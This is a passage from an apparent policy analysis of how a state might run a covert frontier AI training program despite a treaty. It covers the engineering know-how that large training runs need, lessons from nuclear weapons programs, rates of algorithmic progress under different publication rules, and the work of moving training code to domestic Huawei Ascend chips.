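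A state that has chips but no leading lab would have serious trouble finding 150 such people. South Korea's teams show that a rich country with its own AI industry can find forty or fifty, but a country that mainly rents out data centers may have almost none. If the state recruited from the 5,000, their employers would notice them leaving, and many of the Chinese members of that group now need permission to travel. The state could probably find 200 good programmers among its own graduates, but not the few people who have already run a large cluster or chosen the design for an expensive training run.

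## What experience with large training runs is worth

In each short step of a large training run, thousands of chips work on separate pieces of the data or the model, exchange their results and update the model together. None of them can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so a single fault can idle the whole cluster. Experienced engineers find such faults quickly, and they can usually tell a broken machine from a model that has stopped learning.

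### What goes wrong and how engineers fix it

Most interruptions to large training runs have ordinary physical causes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected stops in the largest Llama 3 training run. After a failure, software replaces the broken server with a spare and restarts training from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run.

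Slow machines and stuck networks are harder to find because nothing crashes. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a cluster at the Chinese company ByteDance in which about 0.5% of the machines were much slower than the rest and slowed all the others down. Engineers found the slow machines only by timing the same work on every machine. Network connections also dropped for a few seconds at a time, long enough for the default settings to abort the run, so the engineers lengthened the time limit and checked cables more strictly. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a stuck run may write nothing to its logs for 30 or 60 minutes, until a timer expires.

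Chips occasionally return a wrong number without any error message, and the error spreads when chips combine their results. Google estimated that this silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta run on about 32,000 chips in which corrupted or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days.

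A model can also fail to learn even when the hardware works. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, which should fall steadily but sometimes jumps (a loss spike) or keeps climbing. After a spike in the training of Falcon-180B, which used 4,096 chips, the developers returned to an earlier checkpoint and skipped a billion tokens (word fragments) of data, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023). Some of these problems come from badly chosen hyperparameters, the settings for a run. One of these is the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. A rate that is too high can wreck a run, while one that is too low produces a worse model without disrupting training, so the team may never find out how much better the model could have been.

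Teams choose these settings by measuring how the loss changes with size in small trial runs, which also expose bad data. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, dropped parts of a public text collection because those parts destabilized a model less than a hundredth of the planned size. But experience helps most with problems that appear only at full scale. Wan and colleagues warn that these include some programming errors, and Scher's practitioners described flaws in research ideas that also appear only then.

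### Three runs on record

Between November 2021 and January 2022, Meta trained OPT-175B, a model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3 in size and design. It then published the team's logbook so that others could build on the work, as Meta AI explained in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. The logbook has 114 pages and covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people, according to a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*.

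Zhang and colleagues took most of their hyperparameters from GPT-3, but their training run was still interrupted many times. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team replaced over 100 servers. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and returned to an earlier checkpoint. They also tried another optimizer mid-run and abandoned it when progress stalled. Even so, the finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on most of the tests they ran.

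ByteDance's run used more than 10,000 chips for several weeks and restarted over 100 times. Its software found and repaired more than 90% of the faults without human help. Diagnosing a fault usually took less than ten minutes, and making up the lost work usually took less than 15.

Llama 3's engineers had 47 planned interruptions as well as the 419 unexpected ones mentioned earlier, but they had to do significant manual work only three times. They saw few loss spikes and never had to intervene to correct divergence.

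| Run | Chips | Period | Interruptions | Utilization | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 63 days | about 105 restarts for hardware | about 35% | 52–59% |
| MegaScale | over 10,000 | several weeks | over 100 restarts | 55% (in a test on 12,288 chips) | over 90% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | 466 | 41% | over 90% |

The share of time the OPT run spent training comes from *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website that compares the run's total computation with the calendar time it took. Meta's reported speed works out at 47% of the chips' peak, but it seems to include arithmetic that the chips repeated to save memory. Without the repeated arithmetic, utilization is about 35%.

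Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of the hardware's theoretical capacity that went to useful training. It was about 20% for OPT and at least 37% for Llama 3, so Meta nearly doubled the share while using 16 times as many chips. Because the two runs used different chips and models, the comparison is only a rough measure of how much the experience Meta gained between them helped.

### What has become routine

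Losing a few percent of training time is now normal on clusters larger than most of those a state could plausibly hide. Wan and colleagues kept 9,600 chips training for 97% of a three-month run, and Salpekar and colleagues report 95–97% for the run on about 32,000 chips. ByteDance's system also allows for human error. If a fault appears after engineers change the code, the system can restore the previous version to test whether the fault disappears.

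Smaller teams manage with simpler methods. The developers of the open model K2 trained it on 480 chips and had hardware problems almost every week, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). They coped by keeping four spare servers and saving their progress often. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) covers models trained with Nvidia's NeMo, a free software package, on a cluster so new that it had not yet opened to other users. Hardware failures lengthened the training only slightly.

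Good recovery software makes a large difference. *HLAT* (2024) reports that a training system on Amazon's Trainium chips was running 78% of the time when people restarted it by hand and 99% once recovery was automatic. Software that speeds up training makes about as much difference. On 12,288 chips, ByteDance raised utilization from 41% with Megatron-LM, the free software it had started from, to 55% with its own improvements. A newcomer using only Megatron-LM could therefore have had about three-quarters of ByteDance's speed.

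Teams also learn quickly. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a developer that lost much of its progress to restarts in one large run. A month later, the developer trained a model with 123 billion parameters and lost much less, because it had improved its software and saved its progress more often.

A skilled team can still fail on unfamiliar hardware, as DeepSeek's reported trouble training on Huawei chips suggests. Running a cluster well also doesn't guarantee a good model, as Meta's later setbacks showed.

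### How losses grow with the size of the cluster

A chip fails about once in 80,000 to 100,000 hours of use, or roughly once a decade, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). The Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly once every 50,000 chip-hours, counting failures of memory, cables, servers and software as well as chips. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would stop every five hours.

Let *F* be the average running time between failures, *C* the time between checkpoints, and *R* the time it takes to notice a failure, fix it and restart. On average a failure strikes halfway between two checkpoints, so the chips must repeat half an interval of work:

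*useful share of time = (F − C/2) / (F + R)*

Suppose a practiced team saves its training progress every 10 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart after a failure, while an inexperienced team saves every hour and takes 90 minutes to restart.

| Chips | Time between failures | Lost by practiced team | Lost by inexperienced team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 0.5% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 5% | 31% |
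| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 38% | nearly everything |

The same amount of training involves about the same number of failures on a small cluster as on a large one, but each failure idles fewer chips. Inexperience therefore wastes less compute on small clusters, which are also easier to hide. But losses on a small cluster stay low only if the hardware is reliable. *TrainMover* (2024) cites 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips at Meta, a failure rate per chip six times higher than in the example. At that rate, the inexperienced team would lose 21% even on a 1,024-chip cluster.

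The chips pause while they copy their state, so saving more often takes up more computing time. The best interval between saves is roughly the square root of 2 × pause × *F*. With 10,000 chips, that is seven minutes for a five-second pause and 55 minutes for a five-minute pause. ByteDance's engineers got the pause down to several seconds. The inexperienced team would lose about another 8% of its computing time if it paused for five minutes every hour.

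Very large clusters are hard for anyone to run. Salpekar and colleagues found that a training run on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by dividing the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so that when one group fails, the others keep training while it recovers.

### Lessons from nuclear weapons

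The best-known argument for the importance of tacit knowledge comes from the history of the atomic bomb. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi make it in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), for which they interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American design work at Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

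Copying the result was also slow. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. The Soviet team's leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said the stolen material had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

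Britain had even better information, because about twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and could write a manual from memory. It still took five years to build a bomb. Britain first planned for fewer than 400 staff at its atomic research establishment, but by 1952 the program had over 5,000.

MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that these timings are weaker evidence than they seem, because each program also had to produce its own nuclear material and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. A covert AI program that already has its chips is past the stage that corresponds to producing that material. The first tests by countries that built nuclear weapons after the United States also all seem to have succeeded, which is evidence against the view that know-how is nearly impossible to acquire from outside.

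Further evidence against them comes from an American experiment in which three young physicists without weapons experience designed a bomb from public sources (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). But they only had to produce a design, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with building the bomb.

### Which parts of the comparison hold for software

Soviet engineers still had to make every part that Fuchs described, whereas a copied training program works as well as the original on the same kind of cluster. It contains the time limits, restart rules and diagnostic tests that its developers added after earlier failures, and a new team benefits from them without knowing about those failures. Hyperparameters are just as easy to copy. Meta, for example, published Llama 3's learning rate and the points at which its engineers increased the amount of data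 per step.

AI engineers can also practice more easily than bomb designers, who formed their judgment partly through rare and conspicuous nuclear tests. A training team sees the loss after every step and can rehearse failures on a few dozen chips. Engineers also know from published models that a goal is reachable. The Soviet bomb program similarly saved effort by concentrating on a design that had already worked. The advantage of following others largely disappears when a program tries to go beyond what they have achieved.

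The comparison holds better for diagnosis. In one month, ByteDance's largest jobs crashed 62 times with the same kind of memory error. Engineers' own code caused 41 of these crashes, and the infrastructure caused 21. Software can narrow down the causes, but somebody has to decide whether to replace a machine, undo a change or let the run continue. A state that copied code written for a different network or type of chip would have to make these decisions more often.

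Iraq's nuclear program shows the risk of relying on purchased technology. Iraq bought specialized machines and computer programs abroad, but a lack of skilled staff held it back, and it had not built a bomb by 1991. That lack was only part of the reason it failed, since an Israeli air raid and the difficulty of enriching uranium also delayed the program.

### Stolen know-how and hired veterans

Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American bomb project to the Soviet Union, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. That is enough to convey detailed engineering as well as basic ideas. The essay concludes that the theft probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviets could have built one within a few years without it.

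Someone stealing AI secrets would look for internal code, run logs and notes on failed experiments. These would save many mistakes for a newcomer, who could test the code on a small cluster straight away. A sense of which research ideas are promising is harder to steal. But *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie as acknowledging that some tacit knowledge has merely not been written down yet. Much of what cluster engineers know seems to be like this. Lohn points out that companies are now putting such knowledge into digital form so that AI agents can use it, which also makes it easier to steal.

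Experienced people have judgment that files don't contain, but each of them knows only part of the work. The British veterans of Los Alamos had gaps in their practical knowledge because none of them had worked on some of the tasks. Similarly, a program whose only experienced hire was a network specialist could still choose a bad learning rate. Since nine people apparently did most of the work on OPT, a handful of veterans with different specialties might cover the essentials and train the rest of the staff.

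Trust is another obstacle. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that Soviet spies brought out of the United States were of limited use because of doubts about their loyalty. For the same reason, a covert program might hesitate to give a foreign engineer the access to the whole system that finding faults requires.

### Delay and waste for different cheaters

A state that has chips but no AI lab could plausibly get only about half as much useful computing from its first run on 10,000 chips as an expert team would. Using free software instead of ByteDance's improved version would reduce useful computing by a factor of about 1.3, and slow recovery from failures would reduce it by another 1.4 to 1.5, for a combined factor of almost 2. The improvement from OPT to Llama 3 was about the same size. Good recovery software would remove much of this loss, and practice would reduce it further.

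Such a state would also need time to assemble a team, rehearse and perhaps repeat a failed run. Six to eighteen months is a reasonable guess, with the lower end more likely if it hires veterans or steals a working system. The estimate may be too low, because teams that fail seldom publish their logs. It also assumes that the state copies a known kind of model on familiar chips.

The United States and China would lose much less, since they could transfer their code and people who already do this work. They might lose several percent of their computing and a few months because the site would be new and the staff smaller. A state with a competent lab behind the frontier would lose an amount somewhere in between. If its engineers had already run thousands of chips, its losses would probably be closer to those of the United States and China.

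A long ban would narrow these differences only slowly. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the skill of making nuclear weapons might disappear after about two generations without practice. AI skills could become outdated sooner because chips and software change so fast, but many engineers would stay in practice through the training a treaty still allowed and the daily running of declared data centers.

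## Whether a secret program can keep up with new methods

A competent team with working software can still fall behind if it doesn't learn of better training methods that other developers find. If methods improve threefold a year, as assumed earlier, they would make up for a thirtyfold shortage of chips in a little over three years. Other estimates of that rate give times from eighteen months to more than a decade.

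### How fast methods improve

To compare two training methods, researchers ask how much compute each needs to reach the same performance:

*compute-equivalent gain = FLOP the old method needs ÷ FLOP the new method needs*

A gain of 4 means that adopting the new method helps a developer as much as buying four times as many chips.

Researchers have to estimate the yearly growth of this gain because they can't observe it directly. Some measure how quickly the compute used to train models of similar ability fell from one release to the next. Others fit a statistical model to the compute, ability and release date of many models at once. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The figure's 95% confidence interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64. Anson Ho reviews the later estimates in Epoch AI's *The least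 understood driver of AI progress* and guesses that the rate is now around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

The intervals are so wide because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used and benchmarks become too easy to measure progress within a few years. Developers also tune their models to the benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. Public data on post-training compute is too sparse to estimate a trend, although Ho's guess is meant to include that stage.

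Much of the measured progress comes from data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they gave an improvement of only 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han expect the frontier to have gained more, partly because much research on methods goes into making huge runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. Beren Millidge makes a similar case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) by comparing two open models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on barely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test questions.

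A covert program can get an idea from a researcher's memory, but not a trillion words of cleaned text. Unless the owner publishes the dataset, someone has to copy it or build another.

### Where a covert program would get its methods

A secret program can get new methods most easily from published papers, which even strong labs depend on. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 17 pre-training innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five. The true share may be even lower because developers tend to cite their own work.

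Open-weight models let a secret program benefit from methods it doesn't know. Some developers also explain how they trained these models, as Meta and DeepSeek did in detail for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But the weights don't reflect methods developed after their release.

Frontier companies can keep their best methods to themselves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that some innovations also depend on private data or suit only one company's combination of models and hardware. These barriers slow followers, but developers with small budgets keep improving as long as some methods spread.

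Leaks and theft would supply some of the rest. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* predicted that highly valuable algorithmic secrets would get out. The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains that such secrets are very hard to protect because people can often memorize them. A program that gets nothing from these sources has to do its own research.

### What a new method costs to find

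Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated how much computing power such research takes by looking at 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models they build on. These include the Transformer, optimizers, number formats and ways of splitting a training run across chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP of all the models trained for the original paper and noted the peak speed of the hardware used.

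Half of the innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Nine of these took almost no computing, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and a few training steps are enough to test them. Some of the nine still required many chips at once. One method for splitting up a training run was developed on hardware equal to about 485 H100s.

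Twenty-four of the 36 innovations used less than 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would start supervising training runs, and none reached 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which it would prohibit them. The draft applies these limits to single runs, whereas Barnett's totals cover whole papers, so the individual runs were smaller still. The innovation that used the most compute, training a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could repeat that work in 11 days at 40% utilization.

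Barnett's other main finding, that about half of the innovations needed no more than 8 H100s, is less well supported. The paper lists hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for none of the eight dated 2024. Seven of those eight took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, so they probably needed larger clusters. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of computing, the FLOP per innovation also grew 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware needed grew 2.1-fold. If these trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP.

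These totals cover only the experiments that researchers reported, so they leave out failed ideas, later tests at larger scale, and everything that closed companies never published. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to limit their use, and a team with few chips could probably have managed with less compute. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods dramatically.

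### Gains that appear only at scale

A method that took few resources to find may still need a great deal of compute to deliver its full benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They changed one feature of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute it then needed. Most features made a difference of less than a factor of two. Even with generous allowances for data and other untested factors, the total gain for small models stayed below 100-fold.

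Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolated this widening gap to a training run of about 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and this gain also depends on scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that the team could reconstruct.

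The size of this effect is uncertain. Ho and colleagues earlier looked for changes in how methods scale and judged them negligible. The Epoch AI essay finds the newer result from Gundlach and colleagues persuasive but criticizes its extrapolation, which spans five orders of magnitude from LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data and covered methods only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

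Earlier studies may have counted two things as progress in methods: the discovery of new methods, and the growing benefit of existing ones as developers bought more chips. A covert program with a fixed number of chips would not gain from the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that, when benefits depend on scale, the same discoveries can add much more capability with a large training budget than with a small one.

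Estimates that leave out the benefit of growing budgets are much lower. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. This excludes the Transformer itself and well-chosen settings. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience training language models.

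The table shows how long a program that received every improvement would take to make up for a thirtyfold shortage of chips and reach the level the leading labs had when the agreement began.

| Yearly improvement | Basis | Time to make up a thirtyfold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Byrnes, core learning algorithm only | 13 years |
| 1.57× | Patel and Han, small models, data and methods | 7.5 years |
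| 3× | Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 3.1 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI essay, including post-training | 1.5 years |

The two lower rates are probably too low for a covert program. With 1,000 H100s, it could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, a million times more than Patel and Han's largest models used, so it would benefit from many methods that do little for small models. The tenfold rate is probably too high, since it includes gains from data and training tasks that the program couldn't always copy. If research elsewhere continued at its recent pace and the results got out, three to eight years would be a reasonable guess.

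### Why testing uses up hidden chips

Confirming that an idea works can take far more computing power than finding it. The Transformer's inventors used eight chips with a combined peak speed less than a tenth of one H100's, but most of its advantage appeared only in far larger runs. Scher cites practitioners who have found that many other ideas work only in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a team that ran only small tests would discard them.

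If a covert team tests ten ideas, each at a tenth of the planned run's size, the tests use as much of its hidden compute as the run itself. A leading lab has enough compute to do this repeatedly. A covert program would do better to copy methods that others have already tested at scale, because it then gets the test results as well as the idea. Scher points out that if it had to run such experiments itself, the extra computing would make it easier to detect.

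### Publishing everything or restricting research

How much a covert program could copy would depend on the treaty. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* favors publishing almost all AI research. Anyone could get code, documents and experimental results on request, and members of the public could buy computing time at the declared research sites to run their own experiments. Model weights, some settings and much of the training data would stay inside the sites. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make the weights hard to smuggle out.

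The AI Futures Project estimates very roughly that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this arrangement, with large datasets accounting for much of the rest. It expects 47% to leak if researchers instead worked inside a secured site, went home regularly and published only censored reports, and 14% if they had to stay on the site and could send nothing out.

Suppose methods at declared labs improved threefold a year and these percentages apply to the growth on a logarithmic scale. The covert program's methods would then improve 2.1-fold a year with full publication, 1.7-fold with censored reports and 1.2-fold with confinement. The program would need about 5, 7 or 22 years, respectively, to make up the thirtyfold shortage, not counting its own discoveries.

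The project accepts the faster leak because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert programs. With full publication, outside experts could check companies' safety claims, and companies would gain little by racing to find methods their competitors could read about immediately. If Plan A's limits on algorithmic research slowed progress at declared labs to 1.5-fold a year, the covert program would need more than 12 years even with full publication.

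The MIRI draft would ban much of this research instead. If the ban cut research effort to 10% of its earlier level, the upper end of Scher's informal range, and discoveries fell in proportion, methods would improve by only 12% a year and the thirtyfold shortage would take about 31 years to make up. This probably overstates the delay, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first, the covert program would make discoveries of its own, and published papers would remain available. A ban would also be hard to enforce against small experiments, though enforcement would become easier if typical innovations required increasingly large experiments, as Barnett projects.

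With full publication, a secret program would improve faster than under a ban, but so would the declared labs, which would have far more chips. Under a ban, the declared labs would barely improve. A secret program with 10,000 H100s could exceed the largest legal training run within days and might soon have the best AI in the world, though it would still be many years from superintelligence. A ban is therefore better at delaying the most dangerous systems, but it gives a successful cheater a larger lead over everyone else.

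### A much more efficient algorithm

These estimates assume that future methods will resemble present ones. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that superintelligence will come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. The same human brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets, and its blueprint is simple enough to fit in the genome. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and far more powerful algorithm has yet to be discovered.

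Byrnes guesses that such an algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. Once the approach had produced anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work, and at most about two years. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then do the same.

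If this is right, finding a hidden cluster would help very little, because a cheating state would not need one. A rule requiring everyone to publish would spread the algorithm immediately. Restrictions might delay its discovery, but Byrnes expects it to be discovered by people who experiment with toy models and post their results online, and thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate such people.

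Gundlach and colleagues found that, over the past decade, methods for small models improved slowly and the largest gains required large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this pattern, in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough compute to use them. In that case, someone with one graphics card might invent the successor to the Transformer but could not recognize its value or get much use from it, and developers with the most chips would still be ahead.

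Byrnes answers that this history is specific to language models, which depend on huge amounts of data and compute. LSTMs and Transformers already benefit differently from additional compute, so the record of either is weak evidence about an algorithm of another kind. Byrnes also counts the slow improvement since 2018 as support, because it suggests that researchers soon get close to the limit of any one approach and that a new approach would reach its own limit just as quickly.

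The brain is evidence that efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone is close to reproducing it or that one graphics card could run the result. Byrnes acknowledges that decades of well-funded work have not uncovered the algorithm. Still, the evidence on scale can't rule out such an algorithm, since it comes mainly from two changes to one family of models. A covert program would have no advantage in the search, because hidden chips would matter little and most of the researchers who might succeed would be working elsewhere.

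## Moving training software to domestically made chips

Most published training code is written for Nvidia chips, and a state that trains on other chips has to adapt it. This matters for verification because a state's own factories are the most likely source of chips that don't appear in foreign sales records. Nvidia and its distributors keep sales records that investigators may be able to obtain, but a domestic factory can supply a domestic data center without creating any records abroad.

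China is the main example of a state that would have to move training software to its own chips. Huawei makes the Ascend series, and *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) names six other Chinese suppliers of AI chips. The United States would have little trouble with this, since most training software already runs on American-designed chips. A state that only rents out data centers would own imported chips.

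Even Ascend chips have not been made entirely in China. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, trace part of the supply to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and identify high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck. Foreign suppliers' records can therefore still help investigators estimate how many of the older chips exist.

### From model code to the chip

Researchers describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch as a series of operations on large tables of numbers. The framework passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that carries it out on one type of chip. A compiler turns the kernel's source code into the chip's own instructions, and a communication library moves results between chips. On Nvidia hardware, all of this depends on CUDA, the company's programming platform. Huawei's counterpart is CANN. Huawei began releasing CANN as open source in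 August 2025 to attract developers, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026).

| Layer | On Nvidia | On Ascend | Work needed to move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter | Little, unless the model's shape suits the chip badly |
| Training framework | Megatron-LM | Megatron with Huawei's MindSpeed | A new plan for splitting the model across chips |
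| Kernel language and compiler | CUDA, TileLang | Ascend C, TileLang | A new compiler, or new low-level code for every kernel |
| Kernels | Nvidia's and others' libraries | CANN's and DeepSeek's libraries | Rewriting, then tuning for speed |
| Communication | NCCL | HCCL | New routes and timing for a different network |

Most of the work is in the lower rows, because the chips are built differently. An Ascend chip has separate cores for multiplying matrices and for simpler work such as normalization, and each kind loads its own code. It also has a small general-purpose processor for irregular tasks, and the Ascend 950 adds an engine that handles communication. Anyone moving an Nvidia kernel has to decide again which part of the chip does each task and when each part waits for the others.

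TileLang reduces this work. Programmers describe an operation in terms of blocks of data, and TileLang's compiler produces the low-level code. Once a new chip has a good compiler, engineers can reuse much of their existing kernel design, though they still have to tune it.

A model can run correctly on a new chip and still be too slow to use. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, AMD's MI355X chips produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, because many operations had no optimized kernel and ran as generic PyTorch code. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, almost entirely by replacing the generic code with optimized kernels. AMD is an experienced manufacturer working on its own chip, so a less expert team could take much longer to reach a usable speed.

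### Why training is harder to move than inference

Inference, the running of a finished model, only passes data forward through the network. Training also has a backward pass, which calculates gradients, or how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Nearly every forward kernel needs a matching backward kernel, and the chips have to either store intermediate results until the backward pass uses them or recompute them.

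Small numerical errors also do more harm in training than in inference, because they change the parameters that every later step builds on instead of affecting just one answer. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that saves memory and time. Huawei's Ascend 910C does not natively support it. Cunningham notes that DeepSeek has run finished models on the 910C by converting them to 8-bit integers. That works for fixed parameters, but gradients vary over a much wider range than 8-bit integers cover well.

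Two correct kernels can give different results because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. To keep reinforcement learning stable, DeepSeek wrote kernels that always add in the same order. Shan and colleagues explain that a fixed order rules out many common ways of speeding up a kernel, so DeepSeek recovered some speed by tailoring kernels to the exact sizes of its matrices. A team moving DeepSeek's training code to another chip would have to repeat this work or give up the stability.

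Some errors produce no warning. Nvidia's own inference software had a kernel that worked for only one model width, and a check that stopped it from running on others. When the check blocked DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia's engineers removed it. The software then ran but produced corrupted output, and nobody noticed for about a week. Users can see when inference produces nonsense, but the same mistake in a training run might show up only as a model that learns slightly worse than it should.

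Training also depends on every chip in the cluster working together, so one slow connection holds up all of them. For inference, an operator can run many independent copies of the model on separate groups of chips. Huawei's demonstration of a V4 model used groups of 16. If one group fails, its users lose their requests, but the other groups keep running. Slow connections during training are a bigger problem for mixture-of-experts models, because their chips constantly pass tokens to each other. These models, which include most of the largest recent ones, contain many specialized subnetworks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them.

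The performance estimates reflect all this. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's inference performance. Cunningham estimates that matching one of Nvidia's newer GB300s takes three to five Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in training.

Reinforcement learning involves both training and inference, but most of its computing goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is inference. Domestic chips can therefore take over much of post-training before they are good enough for pre-training. An inspector would overlook this use if they dismissed a hidden Ascend cluster because nobody had yet trained a frontier model on such chips.

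### The first attempts, in 2025

DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to its well-known R1 model, on Huawei's Ascend chips after Chinese officials encouraged it to use them in early 2025. That August, the Financial Times cited three sources in reporting that the company had run into persistent technical problems, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team never completed a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, and R2 missed its May launch date.

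The reports don't identify the fault. Industry sources told the Financial Times that Chinese chips were behind Nvidia's in stability, connections between chips and software quality. DeepSeek's reliance on FP8 may have added to the difficulty. It then trained V3.1 with a variant of FP8 that it said was meant for domestic chips about to be released, which would fit this explanation.

Huawei did better on the same family of chips in the same months. Its Pangu team trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend chips (*Pangu Ultra*, 2025). The run used 13.2 trillion tokens, which works out to about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's limit. The team reported no loss spikes, which it credited to changes in how it set the network's starting weights and kept its internal values within range.

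The Pangu team raised utilization in two steps. It divided the model's layers among groups of chips that worked like an assembly line, and at first the chips spent 30% of their time waiting for work. Finer scheduling cut this to 7% and brought utilization to 43%. The team then fused several operations into single kernels and let chips compute while they exchanged data, which raised utilization to 52%. Meta reached 41% with Llama 3 on H100s. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models and clusters differ, but they show that Ascend chips can be kept busy. Huawei built on Megatron, the same free software that ByteDance started from, so the upper layers of the training software could be moved to Ascend without a complete rewrite.

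A mixture-of-experts model was harder to train. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes one with 718 billion parameters, which Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Utilization rose from 18.9% on 4,000 chips to 30% after the team reorganized communication, moved some data out of the chips' memory and spread the experts more evenly.

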